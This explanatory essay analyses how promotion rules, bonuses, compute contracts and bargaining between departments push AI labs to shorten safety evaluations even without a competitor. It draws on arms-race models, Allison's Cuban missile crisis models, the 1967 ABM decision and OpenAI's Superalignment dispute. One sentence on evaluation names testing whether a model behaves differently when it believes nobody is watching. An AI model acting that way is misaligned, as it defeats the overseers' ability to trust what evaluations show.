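# Organizational incentives inside AI labs that create race pressure without a rival

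## What race pressure without a rival means

In AI development, race pressure is any force that shortens the time a company allows itself before its next training run or release. Most accounts attribute it to competition, but it can also come from investors, promotion rules, rented computers and promised launch dates, some of which would still create pressure if every competitor shut down. The idea that organizations can race without a rival comes from research on the Cold War, when political scientists argued over whether the United States and the Soviet Union built weapons in response to each other or mostly for reasons of their own.

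People in the field use "lab" to mean a company that trains AI models at or near the frontier of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### From training to release

To build a new model, engineers collect a very large body of text, code and images and run a training program over it for weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. In this stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in the material and gains much of its general ability. The chips and data-center time used for training are called compute. In a second stage, called post-training, staff make the model useful to people by training it on examples of good answers and then rewarding it for succeeding at set tasks, such as writing a program that runs.

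Safety evaluation comes next, though in practice it overlaps with post-training. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, check the model for dangerous abilities or behavior before the lab releases it or uses it internally. They might test whether it would really help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it sees signs that nobody is watching. If the results are bad, the lab can train the model further or add filters and monitoring. Executives then decide whether to release it, and the lab usually publishes a system card, a report on the evaluations.

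Evaluation is the easiest of these stages to shorten. A pretraining run can't finish faster than the chips allow, but someone has to decide when to stop testing for dangerous behavior, because a week without a bad finding never proves that another week would pass without one. If training runs late and the launch date doesn't move, cutting testing is the obvious way to make up the lost days.

### What would remain if every rival stopped

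Race pressure has two parts. Rival-driven pressure comes from what competitors do, or from what the lab believes they do. Self-generated pressure is the part that would remain if every rival stopped. Speed alone is not a sign of either, because a lab can automate its tests and finish the same ones in half the time without anyone pressuring it.

That second definition is a counterfactual in which the lab must know that its competitors have stopped. If they stopped without the lab knowing and its managers went on fearing them, that fear would still be rival-driven pressure, even though it was mistaken.

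The amount of self-generated pressure also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a lab signs a five-year contract for compute because it fears a competitor, and the competitor then disappears. The lab still has to pay for the contract, so it still has a reason to hurry new products to market. This counts as self-generated pressure a month after the competitor disappears, but it may be gone after six years, when the contract has ended. Those who blame competitors for most of the hurry can fairly say that rivalry created this pressure.

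The name "self-generated" is also a little too narrow for what it covers. It includes any pressure that investors and customers, who are outside the lab, would still exert after rivals had stopped.

Three situations are easy to confuse here. In the first, a lab faces a real rival. In February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. People were using ChatGPT in place of a search engine, so Google had an existing product to respond to.

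Another case is a rival that people wrongly believe exists. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Belfield worries about an "AGI gap" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks), modeled on the missile gap of the 1950s. In this scenario, well-meaning American experts become convinced that a Chinese project has a real chance (above 10%) of reaching AGI first. They argue for an all-out effort on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project, which at its peak took 0.4% of US national income, equivalent to about $84 billion a year at the time of the essay. The Chinese project turns out not to be racing, so the American effort has only brought a dangerous technology forward.

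In the last situation, a lab has no rival and doesn't believe it has one. Every large lab today has competitors, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose all labs but one have verifiably stopped, and the remaining lab still cuts two weeks from its evaluations because an investor's next payment depends on a release before the end of the quarter.

A mistaken race resembles a race without a rival because in both the lab has no competitor, but the two need different remedies. Belfield's first piece of advice is to make sure that one is actually in a race, and good information would end a mistaken one. It would not help the lab with the investor, whose managers already know they have no rival.

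### Richardson's equation

Most labs have a real rival and some push of their own at the same time, and a pair of equations from the study of arms races makes the mixture easier to think about. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began the work while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote one equation for each of two hostile countries. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, likens their place in the field to that of supply and demand in economics. The first equation is

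dx/dt = ky − ax + g

In Richardson's model, x and y were the two countries' levels of arms. Here, x is the pace of one lab and y is the pace of its rival, so dx/dt is how quickly the first lab's pace is changing. The term ky makes the lab speed up more when its rival goes faster, and k sets the strength of that response. The term −ax is the restraint from cost, which grows as the lab goes faster. The last term, g, is the pressure from inside the lab, which stays the same whatever the rival does. The second equation has the same form, with the two labs exchanged.

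Richardson called g "grievance", a standing hostility towards an opponent, so reading it as a push from inside departs from his meaning. It keeps its place in the equation as the term that depends on neither side's current level. Richardson's terms have always been open to reinterpretation. Smith notes that the coefficient a could stand for exhaustion from spending, the speed at which a country adjusts towards a target, or bureaucratic inertia. Smith considers this looseness both a strength and a weakness, because it lets the model fit many subjects but leaves unclear what would refute it. Richardson described the equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and attempts to fit them to military spending have found only limited support.

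Suppose both labs have a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 1. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any lab. The pace is steady when dx/dt is zero, and x equals y because the labs are alike. So 0 = 0.3x − 0.5x + 1, which gives x = 5, or g/(a − k) in general. Without the rival, y is zero and the equation becomes 0 = −0.5x + 1, which gives x = 2, or g/a in general. With these values, two-fifths of the pace would remain if the rival disappeared.

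The 3 that a rival adds to each lab's pace also depends on inside push. Without a rival, each lab would run at 2. Once each lab can see the other, it adds k/a, or 0.6, of the other's pace to its own. This first adds 1.2, bringing both to 3.2. Each lab responds to that rise by adding another 0.72, and the increases keep shrinking as both approach 5. A unit of inside push therefore adds 5 to each lab's pace when both labs have it, compared with 2 in a lab with no rival.

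The extra unit need not turn up in both labs at once, and the equations cover that case as well:

| Situation | Lab's steady pace | Rival's steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs have an inside push of 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The rival stops | 2 | 0 |
| The inside push doubles in both labs | 10 | 10 |
| The inside push doubles in the first lab only | 8.125 | 6.875 |
| The first lab loses its inside push, the rival keeps its own | 1.875 | 3.125 |
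| Neither lab has any inside push | 0 | 0 |

When only the first lab's inside push doubles, its own pace rises by 3.125 and its rival's by 1.875, though nothing has changed inside the rival. So a bonus scheme or a financing deadline in one lab can speed up another lab that has neither. The row where the first lab has no inside push shows the same effect in the other direction. The first lab still runs at 1.875, entirely in response to its rival, but that pressure originated in the rival's own inside push.

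The table also shows why people can keep disagreeing about how much of the pace comes from competition. Removing the rival takes away 3 of the 5 units of pace, or 60%, while removing the inside push from both labs takes away all 5. One person can say that competition accounts for most of the speed, another that internal incentives account for all of it, and they can both be right about the same pair of labs. The definition of self-generated pressure settles the matter by convention, counting only what is left after the rivals are removed. Internal pressure still matters when rivals are present. On these numbers, a cut in the inside push slows a lab most in the real race.

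The equation also covers a mistaken race if y is the pace the lab believes its rival has. If the lab believes a rival is running at 5 when none exists, its steady pace is (0.3 × 5 + 1)/0.5 = 5, the same as in the real race. Correcting the mistake would lower its pace only to 2.

The share of the pace that would remain without a rival depends heavily on k, the strength of a lab's response to its rival. Without a rival, the steady pace is 2 whatever the value of k. With a rival, it is 2.5 when k is 0.1, so 80% would remain if the rival disappeared. When k is 0.45, it is 20, so 10% would remain. When k reaches 0.5, it equals a, the restraint from cost, so there is no steady pace and both labs accelerate without limit. In this model, someone who thinks nearly all of the hurry comes from competitors is claiming that k is close to a. That position is coherent, but only evidence about actual labs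 could settle whether it is right.

### Where the idea comes from

The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas held close to the opposite view about nuclear weapons, that k was small and g accounted for most of the buildup. In the 1960s, he started from the American literature on deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it. He recalls in *Dieter Senghaas* (Senghaas, 2013), a collection of his writings, that this led him to a theory that weapons and doctrines on both sides multiplied mainly for internal reasons, and much less through action and reaction than people then supposed. Keeping deterrence going took a joint effort by political leaders, industry, the military and science. Senghaas called the tendency "armament autism", borrowing a psychological term for being closed off from outside reality. The term also implied that governments caught up in deterrence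 had trouble checking their beliefs about the enemy against the facts.

Senghaas's view had not softened much by 1990, when he called the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false", in a passage that Smith quotes. Others thought that he had shut out the evidence himself. Stratmann (1973), in *Vom Autismus kritischer Friedensforschung* ("On the autism of critical peace research"), applied Senghaas's own term to him and two co-authors.

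The international relations scholars Barry Buzan and Eric Herring used the term "arms dynamic" for the whole set of pressures that lead states to acquire and improve weapons, and they are credited with three models of it. In the action-reaction model, states arm because their rivals do. In the domestic structure model, they arm because of internal pressures, such as the interests of the armed services, weapons makers and politicians whose districts hold the factories. In the technological imperative model, weapons improve because technology in general improves, and whatever becomes possible gets built.

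The third model, the technological imperative, has the weakest standing. In *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, Buzan and Herring (1998) reworked Buzan's 1987 textbook and tried to drop its technological determinism. The later book has one chapter on action-reaction, one on domestic structure, and one on how the two relate. The technological imperative is still worth considering for AI. Chips get better every year or two, a larger training run becomes affordable, and somebody proposes it. That pressure would continue if the rivals disappeared, so it is self-generated by the definition, even though it doesn't come from a manager's bonus or an investor's deadline.

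The models are hard to tell apart from outside. Two countries whose military spending grows exponentially may be reacting to each other, but Smith points out that purely internal processes in each could produce the same curve, and so could a third country that worries them both. *Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do* (1984) describes the same problem with a single weapon. Of the three books on the Soviet military that it reviews, one explained Soviet forces by threats from the West, another by bureaucratic politics and the arms industry, and the third by both. The deployment of the SS-20, a Soviet nuclear missile of regional range, fitted several of these explanations equally well.

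When two labs release models in the same week, one may have rushed to respond to the other, or both may have received the same new generation of chips around the same time. The release dates alone are not enough to tell which happened. It helps to know who inside each lab chose the date and what they stood to gain from it.

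## How bargaining between departments produces speed

Political scientists who study governments have found it unreliable to assume that an organization acts like one person. If a lab did, it would be easy to say who chose a release date and why. The best-known alternative comes from Graham Allison of Harvard. His *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) explains President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba three times, each time with a different idea of who or what was deciding. Kennedy ordered the blockade in October 1962, after an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles on the island.

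### Allison's three models

Analysts usually treat a government as a unitary actor that has one set of goals, compares its options and picks the best. Analysts who do this can explain the blockade by showing why a reasonable government in that position would have preferred it to an air strike or a diplomatic protest.

Another explanation treats the government as a collection of large organizations that mostly follow their existing procedures. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted an air strike that would hit only the missiles. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and because American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", they called for extensive bombing. That classification helped to rule out the limited strike, and Kennedy had already chosen the blockade when a closer look in the second week showed that moving a missile took six days.

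Allison's remaining model, bureaucratic politics, holds that an organization's decisions result from bargaining among units with their own interests, not from a single plan. The people who hold jobs in these units share power and disagree about what to do, and the result is often something none of them intended. Allison illustrates this with chess. Someone who could see only the board would assume that each side had one player, but some moves would suggest that several people were bargaining over the pieces. For example, the black rook might make a move that loses black a knight and gains black nothing, but leaves the rook as the king's main guard.

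In this model, "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that people's jobs are a good predictor of their opinions, especially about budgets and purchases. Some other rules directly affect speed. Deadlines determine which issues busy people look at. People who hesitate lose the chance to take part, and people who are unsure lose to those who are sure, so players argue firmly for one side of a question they would privately call 51–49. This puts a safety team at a disadvantage when its honest answer after an evaluation is that it doesn't know yet.

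Bargaining can also slow things down. On October 4, 1962, officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place on October 14. Allison attributed much of the delay to a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over whose pilot would fly. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, attributed only five of the ten days to the quarrel and the rest to engine trouble and bad weather. In both accounts, the quarrel delayed the flight because the plane couldn't leave until the two sides agreed. A model release, by contrast, often has a date already and goes ahead unless someone stops it, so an unresolved argument helps whoever wants to launch.

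### What a unit protects

According to Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, a unit bargains to protect its mission, especially the part its members consider its essence, such as flying combat aircraft for the Air Force. It also protects its budget and its autonomy, meaning control over its own people and methods, and will often accept less money in exchange for more control. It protects morale because people work badly, or leave, when they think their unit's work no longer counts. Krasner, who disliked this approach, listed almost the same interests: budget, autonomy, morale and scope.

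Most units can serve the listed interests only by getting something built, and they want it approved before the money or the leader's attention goes elsewhere. They therefore push for speed, even though speed isn't one of those interests.

### The missile defense of 1967

On September 18, 1967, McNamara gave a speech in San Francisco about anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. He argued that a large ABM system against the Soviet Union would be futile because the Soviets would add more warheads. Then he announced that the United States would build a smaller one against China. Halperin's book on bureaucratic politics opens with this speech, in the chapter *The ABM Puzzle* (2006). If the government were a single actor, only a very odd set of interests could explain why its officials disagreed about what the system was for.

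Halperin was a participant, and Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, acknowledged that some of the account rested on guesses about the positions people took. Declassified records cover part of the same ground. Together they give a fairly clear picture of what the main players wanted and what they got:

| Player | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services | A defense of 25 cities against Soviet attack, at $10 billion over ten years | A smaller system, which they described as a first step |
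| McNamara | No deployment, with a limited system only as a fallback | The fallback |
| President Johnson | A middle course, and arms talks with the Soviet Union | The middle course, without the talks |
| Senior senators on military committees | A large system | A start on one |
| AT&T, the main contractor | The contract, partly as protection against an antitrust suit | The contract |

According to Halperin, AT&T was motivated by a lawsuit unrelated to missiles. The company used its defense work to help fend off the suit, which would have split its research laboratory and manufacturing arm from the rest of the telephone business.

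The bargaining is easiest to follow in the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966), which records Johnson's discussion with McNamara and the Chiefs in Texas that December. They had agreed on the whole defense budget except for five items, including the ABM. General Earle Wheeler, the Chiefs' chairman, pointed out that the Soviets were already building a system around Moscow. McNamara replied that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react to an American one. He expected two decades of escalation, costing each side $31–40 billion and leaving neither better off.

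Johnson asked whether they disagreed about the costs, and McNamara said no. Johnson then asked what explained the difference. McNamara put it down mostly to emotion, since it was extremely hard to defend a policy that seemed to deny Americans protection. He estimated that 40% of Congress would favor the system, 25% would oppose it and the rest could go either way. Congress had already voted $165 million for ABMs, but when McNamara asked its members what they had in mind, they didn't know, except that they wanted to move in that direction.

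McNamara then offered the fallback, a limited system that could protect American missile bases, stop a small Chinese attack between 1975 and 1985, intercept a missile fired by accident, and deal with a small Soviet attack meant as blackmail. Johnson asked twice for a middle ground. Before the discussion ended, he wondered aloud whether everyone could agree to start on a limited basis and see what they could negotiate with the Soviets.

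Johnson's budget message in January 1967 put off the choice. It included about $375 million for producing the system, but Johnson would take no action to deploy it while he tried for talks, and would reconsider if they failed. Halperin links the episode to leaders' tendency to make the smallest decision the moment requires. That small decision still changed the next one, because the money was now in the budget and the failure of talks would reopen the issue. After the San Francisco speech, Time's *The Missing Card* reported that Moscow had never really let talks on limiting ABMs begin.

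By August, McNamara had drafted the speech. Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, advised the president to play down the idea of a "hysterical race" with China, whose leaders had been very cautious in practice. Rostow also reported that McNamara thought it irrational to place the first production orders before December because development problems remained unsolved. In the speech, McNamara announced that production would begin at the end of the year.

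At the meeting in Texas, McNamara warned that it was quite risky to start building a factory before a set of tests planned for 1969. Wheeler answered that work could begin on the components engineers were already sure of. The compromise produced speed by putting production at least a year ahead of the tests, even though McNamara, who announced it, had argued for going slow.

The decision also left the system's purpose unsettled. The Chiefs and leading senators kept describing it as the beginning of a large defense against the Soviet Union, and the early construction would have looked the same if it had been. A 1968 Defense Department memorandum estimated that the cost had risen by $1.3 billion in less than a year, from an original $4.5 billion. It described the decision as marginal and based on the premise that "it would be hard not to buy some new ...".

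Krepon (2009), in *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses*, cites Halperin's explanation that McNamara opposed the ABM system but went along with it because he would not fall out with Johnson over it. The ABM was also becoming a symbol of whether an administration took defense seriously. In Time's *The Rules of the Game*, Leslie Gelb, another Pentagon official of the time, described the custom among officials: "You don't resign, you don't carry your case to the public."

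Domestic politics is another possible explanation for the decision, besides bargaining inside the bureaucracy. Time's *The ABM*, from 1969, attributed the decision at least as much to domestic politics as to foreign threats, and repeated the joke that the system was a defense against Republicans. A later study, *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s*, compared four explanations for why Johnson justified the system as a defense against China while Nixon, in 1969, justified a successor as protection for American missiles. It found that each president's domestic political needs best explained his choice of justification. That finding counts against the bargaining model, because the armed services presumably wanted much the same things under both presidents.

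The Soviet Union was a real rival, though, and its missile defense around Moscow gave the Chiefs their best argument. Without it, the ABM might have stayed in development. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified records, says the Moscow system made the issue more acute, but attributes the decision to pressure from Congress and the Chiefs. Soviet competition probably explains why the government was considering a missile defense at all, while bargaining helps explain why it approved a system that its own defense secretary didn't want, and why production came before the tests.

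### The players in a lab

Labs don't publish minutes like the ones from Texas, so this section applies the model to them by reasoning from what each department does. The division below is simplified, and department names differ from lab to lab.

| Department | What it controls | What a two-week delay costs it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The largest training runs and the plan for the next one | Staff and chips stay tied up with the old model |
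| Product | The launch date, the features and contact with customers | Two weeks of revenue and perhaps a missed target |
| Safety | Evaluation results and advice on whether to release | Goodwill among the other departments, if it asked for the delay |
| Finance | Budgets and contracts for compute | A weaker quarter, with the chips still to pay for |
| Policy | Dealings with governments and public commitments | Little, and it may gain if officials are worried |

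Departments in an AI lab compete for compute much as military services compete for shares of a defense budget. The lab uses compute to train models, run finished models for customers, and run experiments, including safety research. New data centers take a long time to build, so the supply is roughly fixed over a few months, and one department can gain chips only if another gives them up.

Some departments can make a stronger case for chips than others. Product managers can point to customers waiting for capacity. Pretraining staff can use small runs to predict how much better a larger model will be. They also want the next run approved before the current one ends, a pressure much like the follow-on imperative that James Kurth described among weapons makers. Safety researchers may want chips for a study whose best possible result is that nothing is wrong. The chips will probably go to teams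 that can promise something by a date, and other teams will probably learn to attach dates to their requests.

A request for delay faces the same difficulty. Suppose a lab expects a new model to earn $10 million a day. After an ambiguous test, the safety team asks for two more weeks, which would cost $140 million in revenue. The extra testing would cut the chance of a failure costing the lab $20 billion from 2% to 1%, saving $200 million on average. A lab that acted as one person would wait, because it would expect to come out $60 million ahead.

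With departments bargaining, it may well not wait. The $140 million comes out of the product team's results for the quarter, and everyone knows who asked for the delay. The $200 million appears in nobody's results, because on these numbers only one such delay in 100 prevents a failure and no one can tell which one it was. A safety team that won ten of these delays would have cost the lab $1.4 billion, with a 90% chance of having prevented nothing at all. Its requests would have been right every time, and its reputation would probably be terrible. (How the lab pays and promotes the individuals involved can make this better or worse.)

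All of these figures are invented, and the most important assumption is that the lab bears the $20 billion loss. If the public bore most of it, a lab that made decisions as a single actor would also refuse to wait, and bargaining would not explain the refusal. The bargaining model adds to the explanation only when a delay would benefit the lab as a whole and the lab still doesn't delay.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

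The best-documented dispute over compute for safety is at OpenAI. In July 2023, the company set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by that date.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's supply tripled, 20% of the old amount would be less than 7% of the new one. It also wasn't clear how much the team should get in any particular year, which left plenty to bargain over.

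When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also wrote that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Sutskever had announced his departure days earlier without any such complaint. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Soon afterwards, Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to people familiar with the team, it had never received the promised share of compute and OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

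Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left that April, described a slower loss. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports his estimate that the staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He also said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish, which is the sort of thing one would look for under a bargaining model.

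OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI had also created a new committee to advise on safety and security.

Leike and Kokotajlo had both lost arguments inside the company, and people who lose arguments don't always describe them fairly. Even if everything they reported is accurate, it doesn't clearly support the bargaining model. Leike said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, which sounds more like a chief executive who wanted something else than a team outmaneuvered by other departments. A refusal of chips would look the same to the team in either case.

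Reporting lines can matter as much as compute. If a lab's head of safety reports to its head of research, the person who settles an argument over a delay may also be responsible for finishing the next model, and the chief executive may never hear about the dispute. But safety staff inside the research department also see models earlier, and they can change how a model is trained instead of only objecting once it is done.

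### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

Allison claims that an outcome need not match anyone's intention. In the debate about AI labs, a more troubling version of this claim is that a company could risk everyone's lives even if all its employees would prefer that it didn't.

For a company that cares only about money, going bankrupt and destroying the world are equally bad, because it earns nothing afterwards in either case. It would therefore accept a 1% chance of catastrophe to avoid a 2% chance of bankruptcy. Its employees would choose the other way round, but their preference could fail to matter for several reasons. The company may mostly hire people who don't take the danger seriously. An employee who refuses to work on a risky project only delays it briefly until a replacement arrives, so each person has little reason to refuse alone, even if a joint refusal would work. And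 if managers divide up information, few people will know enough to object. A company can drift into these habits without anyone intending harm, simply by keeping what helps it grow.

One objection is that the real explanation is more ordinary. Most people anywhere don't have strong views about where their work is leading, and a lab that doubles its staff every year fills up with people who bring the habits of their last employer. Another objection is that labs hardly ever dismiss people for worrying about catastrophe, and the worried ones mostly leave because they feel sidelined. That is a fair point about motives, but it makes less difference to the outcome, because those people are absent from the next launch meeting whether they were dismissed or chose to leave.

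A more serious objection is that many employees support what their lab is doing, so the company isn't overriding their preferences. They think that if their lab went under, a less careful one would take its place, so keeping it ahead makes the world safer. But people in several labs believe this about their own employer, and they can't all be right. Kokotajlo suspected that incentives played a part. He found it unsurprising that labs decide humanity would benefit if they won, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Whatever its cause, the belief gives employees a reason to keep their lab ahead only while other labs are competing, so the pressure it creates is mostly rival-driven.

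The theory is also hard to test. If someone looks for signs of selective hiring and finds none, a believer can always reply that the selection works indirectly, through "culture fit" or something subtler. Proponents eventually need to specify what evidence would count against the theory.

### Does the leader set the rules?

Critics of Allison made a similar complaint in the 1970s. Krasner's main objection was that the president has more power than the other players. Presidents choose the heads of departments, decide whose advice to hear, and can dismiss people who disagree. Departments get their way mostly on matters that a president has chosen not to attend to. Robert Art made a similar argument in 1973.

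Krasner also thought that the rule that officials' positions depend on the posts they hold often failed in Allison's own case, the missile crisis. The secretary of defense was among the more cautious advisers, and two of the most influential people in the room, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were there because the president trusted them. The rule also fits the ABM decision poorly, since McNamara ran the military's own department and was the main opponent of its plan.

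Krasner also worried, on moral grounds, that if nobody controls the process that produces policy, nobody is to blame for the policy, and leaders may prefer looking ineffectual to looking wrong. Much the same applies to AI labs. A chief executive who blames a rushed release on "the organization" probably appointed the department heads, approved their targets and decided who would attend the launch meeting.

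The ABM case only partly supports Krasner. Johnson decided who took part, and the government's arms control agency had no role in the senior discussions. But he couldn't control how much influence the Joint Chiefs had with senators. Lab leaders face a similar limit when a department has allies outside the company, such as an investor or a very large customer.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, made a different criticism, that the models' assumptions are unclear. They sorted models of decision-making by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share the same goals, whether they reason perfectly, and whether they have full information. The unitary actor model is easy to classify this way, but the organizational routine and bargaining models can share a category because Allison describes conflicting goals and human error in both. Bendor and Hammond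 also considered the bargaining model too complicated in some ways. A theory with that many variables can explain almost any outcome afterwards but predicts little in advance.

Their scheme is useful for labs because it separates conflict from poor coordination. In a lab where everyone wants the same careful release, the evaluators may assume that the product team will wait for their last results, while the product team assumes that no news means no problem. The model then goes out early without any bargaining or conflict of interest. Better communication would fix that, but it would help very little if the product team had read the results and wanted to launch anyway.

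### A lab with a dominant founder

Krasner's argument looks strongest where a founder runs the lab and can remove almost anyone. The founder probably cares about the launch date and the division of compute, so the unitary model should describe those decisions fairly well. Bargaining would then mostly affect what reaches the founder and what happens after the founder decides. For example, someone decides which of forty test results goes on the summary page, and someone else decides whether "almost ready" means three days or three weeks.

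Even a dominant leader needs people to stay. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the company's employees threatened to leave. The board had formal authority over the decision, but it gave way to employees who had none. Kokotajlo thought that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had been "consolidating power" since then, though he had no access to their private dealings. If he was right, bargaining on a very large scale brought OpenAI closer to the unitary model.

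That threat worked partly because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. If every other company stopped developing AI, a leader who wanted to slow down would have less reason to fear losing staff, so even this apparently internal pressure depends in part on rivals.

If every rival stopped, the effect on a lab would depend on which model it fits. In the unitary model, the founder would set the pace, and one who had been racing only because of competitors could slow the whole lab down quickly. In the bargaining model, the departments would still have their targets and their claims on compute, and an order from the top might not be enough to change that. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told the Navy to move its blockade closer to the island to give the Soviet leader more time to think. Allison inferred from the position of the first ship the Navy boarded that the blockade had probably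 stayed where it was. Krasner rejected most of Allison's argument but found him more convincing about what happens to an order after a leader gives it.

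## Promotion, pay and equity

The people who bargain for a department also have their own careers to consider. A product manager who argues for an early launch may be thinking of the department's budget, but probably also of the next promotion and the company's share price. Economists have two standard models of how such rewards affect work, and in both, the rewards can make people hurry even in a lab that has no competitor.

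### Two candidates for one job

A promotion rewards rank, so the better of two candidates gets the job whether the margin is wide or tiny. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared this kind of reward with pay for output. Maloney (2003) sets out the simplest version of their model in lecture notes. Two identical candidates who don't mind risk compete for a first and a second prize. Each chooses how hard to work, and luck then raises or lowers their results.

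The value of extra effort to a candidate is the prize times the chance that the effort decides the outcome. Each candidate therefore works up to the point where

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(e)

Here W₁ − W₂ is the gap in pay between winning and losing, and C′(e) is the burden that a little more effort adds for the candidate. The term g(0) measures how likely luck is to leave the two candidates almost level, so that a little more effort could decide the result.

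Suppose two team leads at a lab want the same promotion, worth $300,000, and executives will choose whoever finishes a similar project sooner. Luck, such as a failed training run or an engineer's illness, changes the gap between their finish times, with a standard deviation of 10 weeks. If luck follows a normal curve, saving one week raises a lead's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. Four percent of $300,000 is $12,000, so saving a week is worthwhile for a lead who would accept less than that for the lost evenings and stress.

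Suppose each further week is harder to save than the last, and both leads stop after saving four weeks, each having put in $24,000 worth of effort. Their odds of promotion are still even, so both would have been better off agreeing not to hurry. But a lead who kept to that agreement while the other broke it would have only a 34% chance of promotion, giving up about $47,000 of expected prize to save $24,000 of effort. The two colleagues therefore have reason to race each other even without an outside rival.

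The pressure is strongest when the contest is close and luck matters little. With a standard deviation of 5 weeks, each week saved would be worth $24,000. If one lead is 20 weeks ahead and the standard deviation is 10 weeks, a week saved is worth only about $1,600 to either lead. Luck that affects both leads equally makes no difference. If new chips arrive a month late, both projects slip by a month and the gap between them stays the same, so neither lead has a reason to slow down, even though the delay would justify moving the launch date.

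Lazear and Rosen showed that, when workers don't mind risk, a well-chosen prize produces the same efficient effort as paying for output directly. A lab that gains $12,000 from each week saved should want its leads to hurry exactly this much, and most labs would gain far more. But a lead can save a week by working harder or by testing less, and the promotion is worth the same either way.

### Shipping and care

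*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. An AI lab can easily measure whether a model has shipped, but care is much harder to measure because usually nobody can tell what an extra day of checking prevented.

A reward for shipping draws effort away from care if the employer can't measure care well enough to reward it too, and if more effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, as it does for anyone who is tired or short of time. The reward can only reduce care that the worker was already taking without a bonus, out of pride or conscience.

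A small example shows the size this can reach. Let s be an employee's effort on shipping, c the effort on care, and b a bonus for each unit of shipping. The employee chooses s and c to make this as large as possible:

6(s + c) + bs − ½s² − ½c² − ½sc

The 6 is the satisfaction of doing either task for its own sake. The squared terms are the growing strain of each task, and the last term makes them substitutes. The best choice satisfies s + ½c = 6 + b and c + ½s = 6. If a unit of shipping is worth 6 to the lab, the results are:

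| Bonus per unit of shipping | Shipping | Care | Value of a unit of care at which this bonus is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Total effort rises from 8 to 12 as care falls to zero, so a manager counting hours would think the employee had become more dedicated. The last column shows the combined gains to the lab and the employee. Each extra unit of shipping reduces care by half a unit, so the best bonus is the value of shipping minus half the value of care, which reaches zero once care is worth 12, twice as much as shipping.

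In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the remedy is to weaken incentives for the task a firm can measure. They used this to explain why so many firms pay flat salaries even when they could measure part of an employee's output. They also suggested splitting jobs, so that people whose work is hard to measure aren't strongly rewarded for doing something else. A separate safety team is partly an example of this, though it still has to bargain with colleagues whose bonuses depend on launching.

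The result reverses when work on one task makes the other easier. Automated tests that catch both ordinary bugs and dangerous behavior let people who are trying to ship take care with less effort. Changing the sign of the last term in the example makes the tasks complements, and a bonus of 3 then raises shipping from 12 to 16 and care from 12 to 14. So whether a launch bonus harms safety depends partly on the lab's tools.

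Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka tested the theory with Chinese factory workers in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018). They offered workers bonuses for quantity and had inspectors check quality without the workers' knowledge. Quality fell as quantity rose, but the effect was statistically clear only among workers whose base pay was a flat rate. Quality had less room to fall among workers on piece rates, who were already paid for quantity. Salaried researchers seem more like the flat-rate group, although factory work is very different from evaluating a model.

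Even if weaker bonuses would help, competition for staff may keep labs from adopting them. *Bonus Culture* (2016), by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, models firms that compete for the most productive workers by offering more and more performance pay, which draws effort away from risk management and cooperation. In the model, a single employer with no competition for staff would keep bonuses lower to save money. Some of the pressure from bonuses inside a lab may therefore come from rivals in hiring, but these include trading firms and ordinary software companies, which would still be there if every other lab stopped.

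### What gets people promoted

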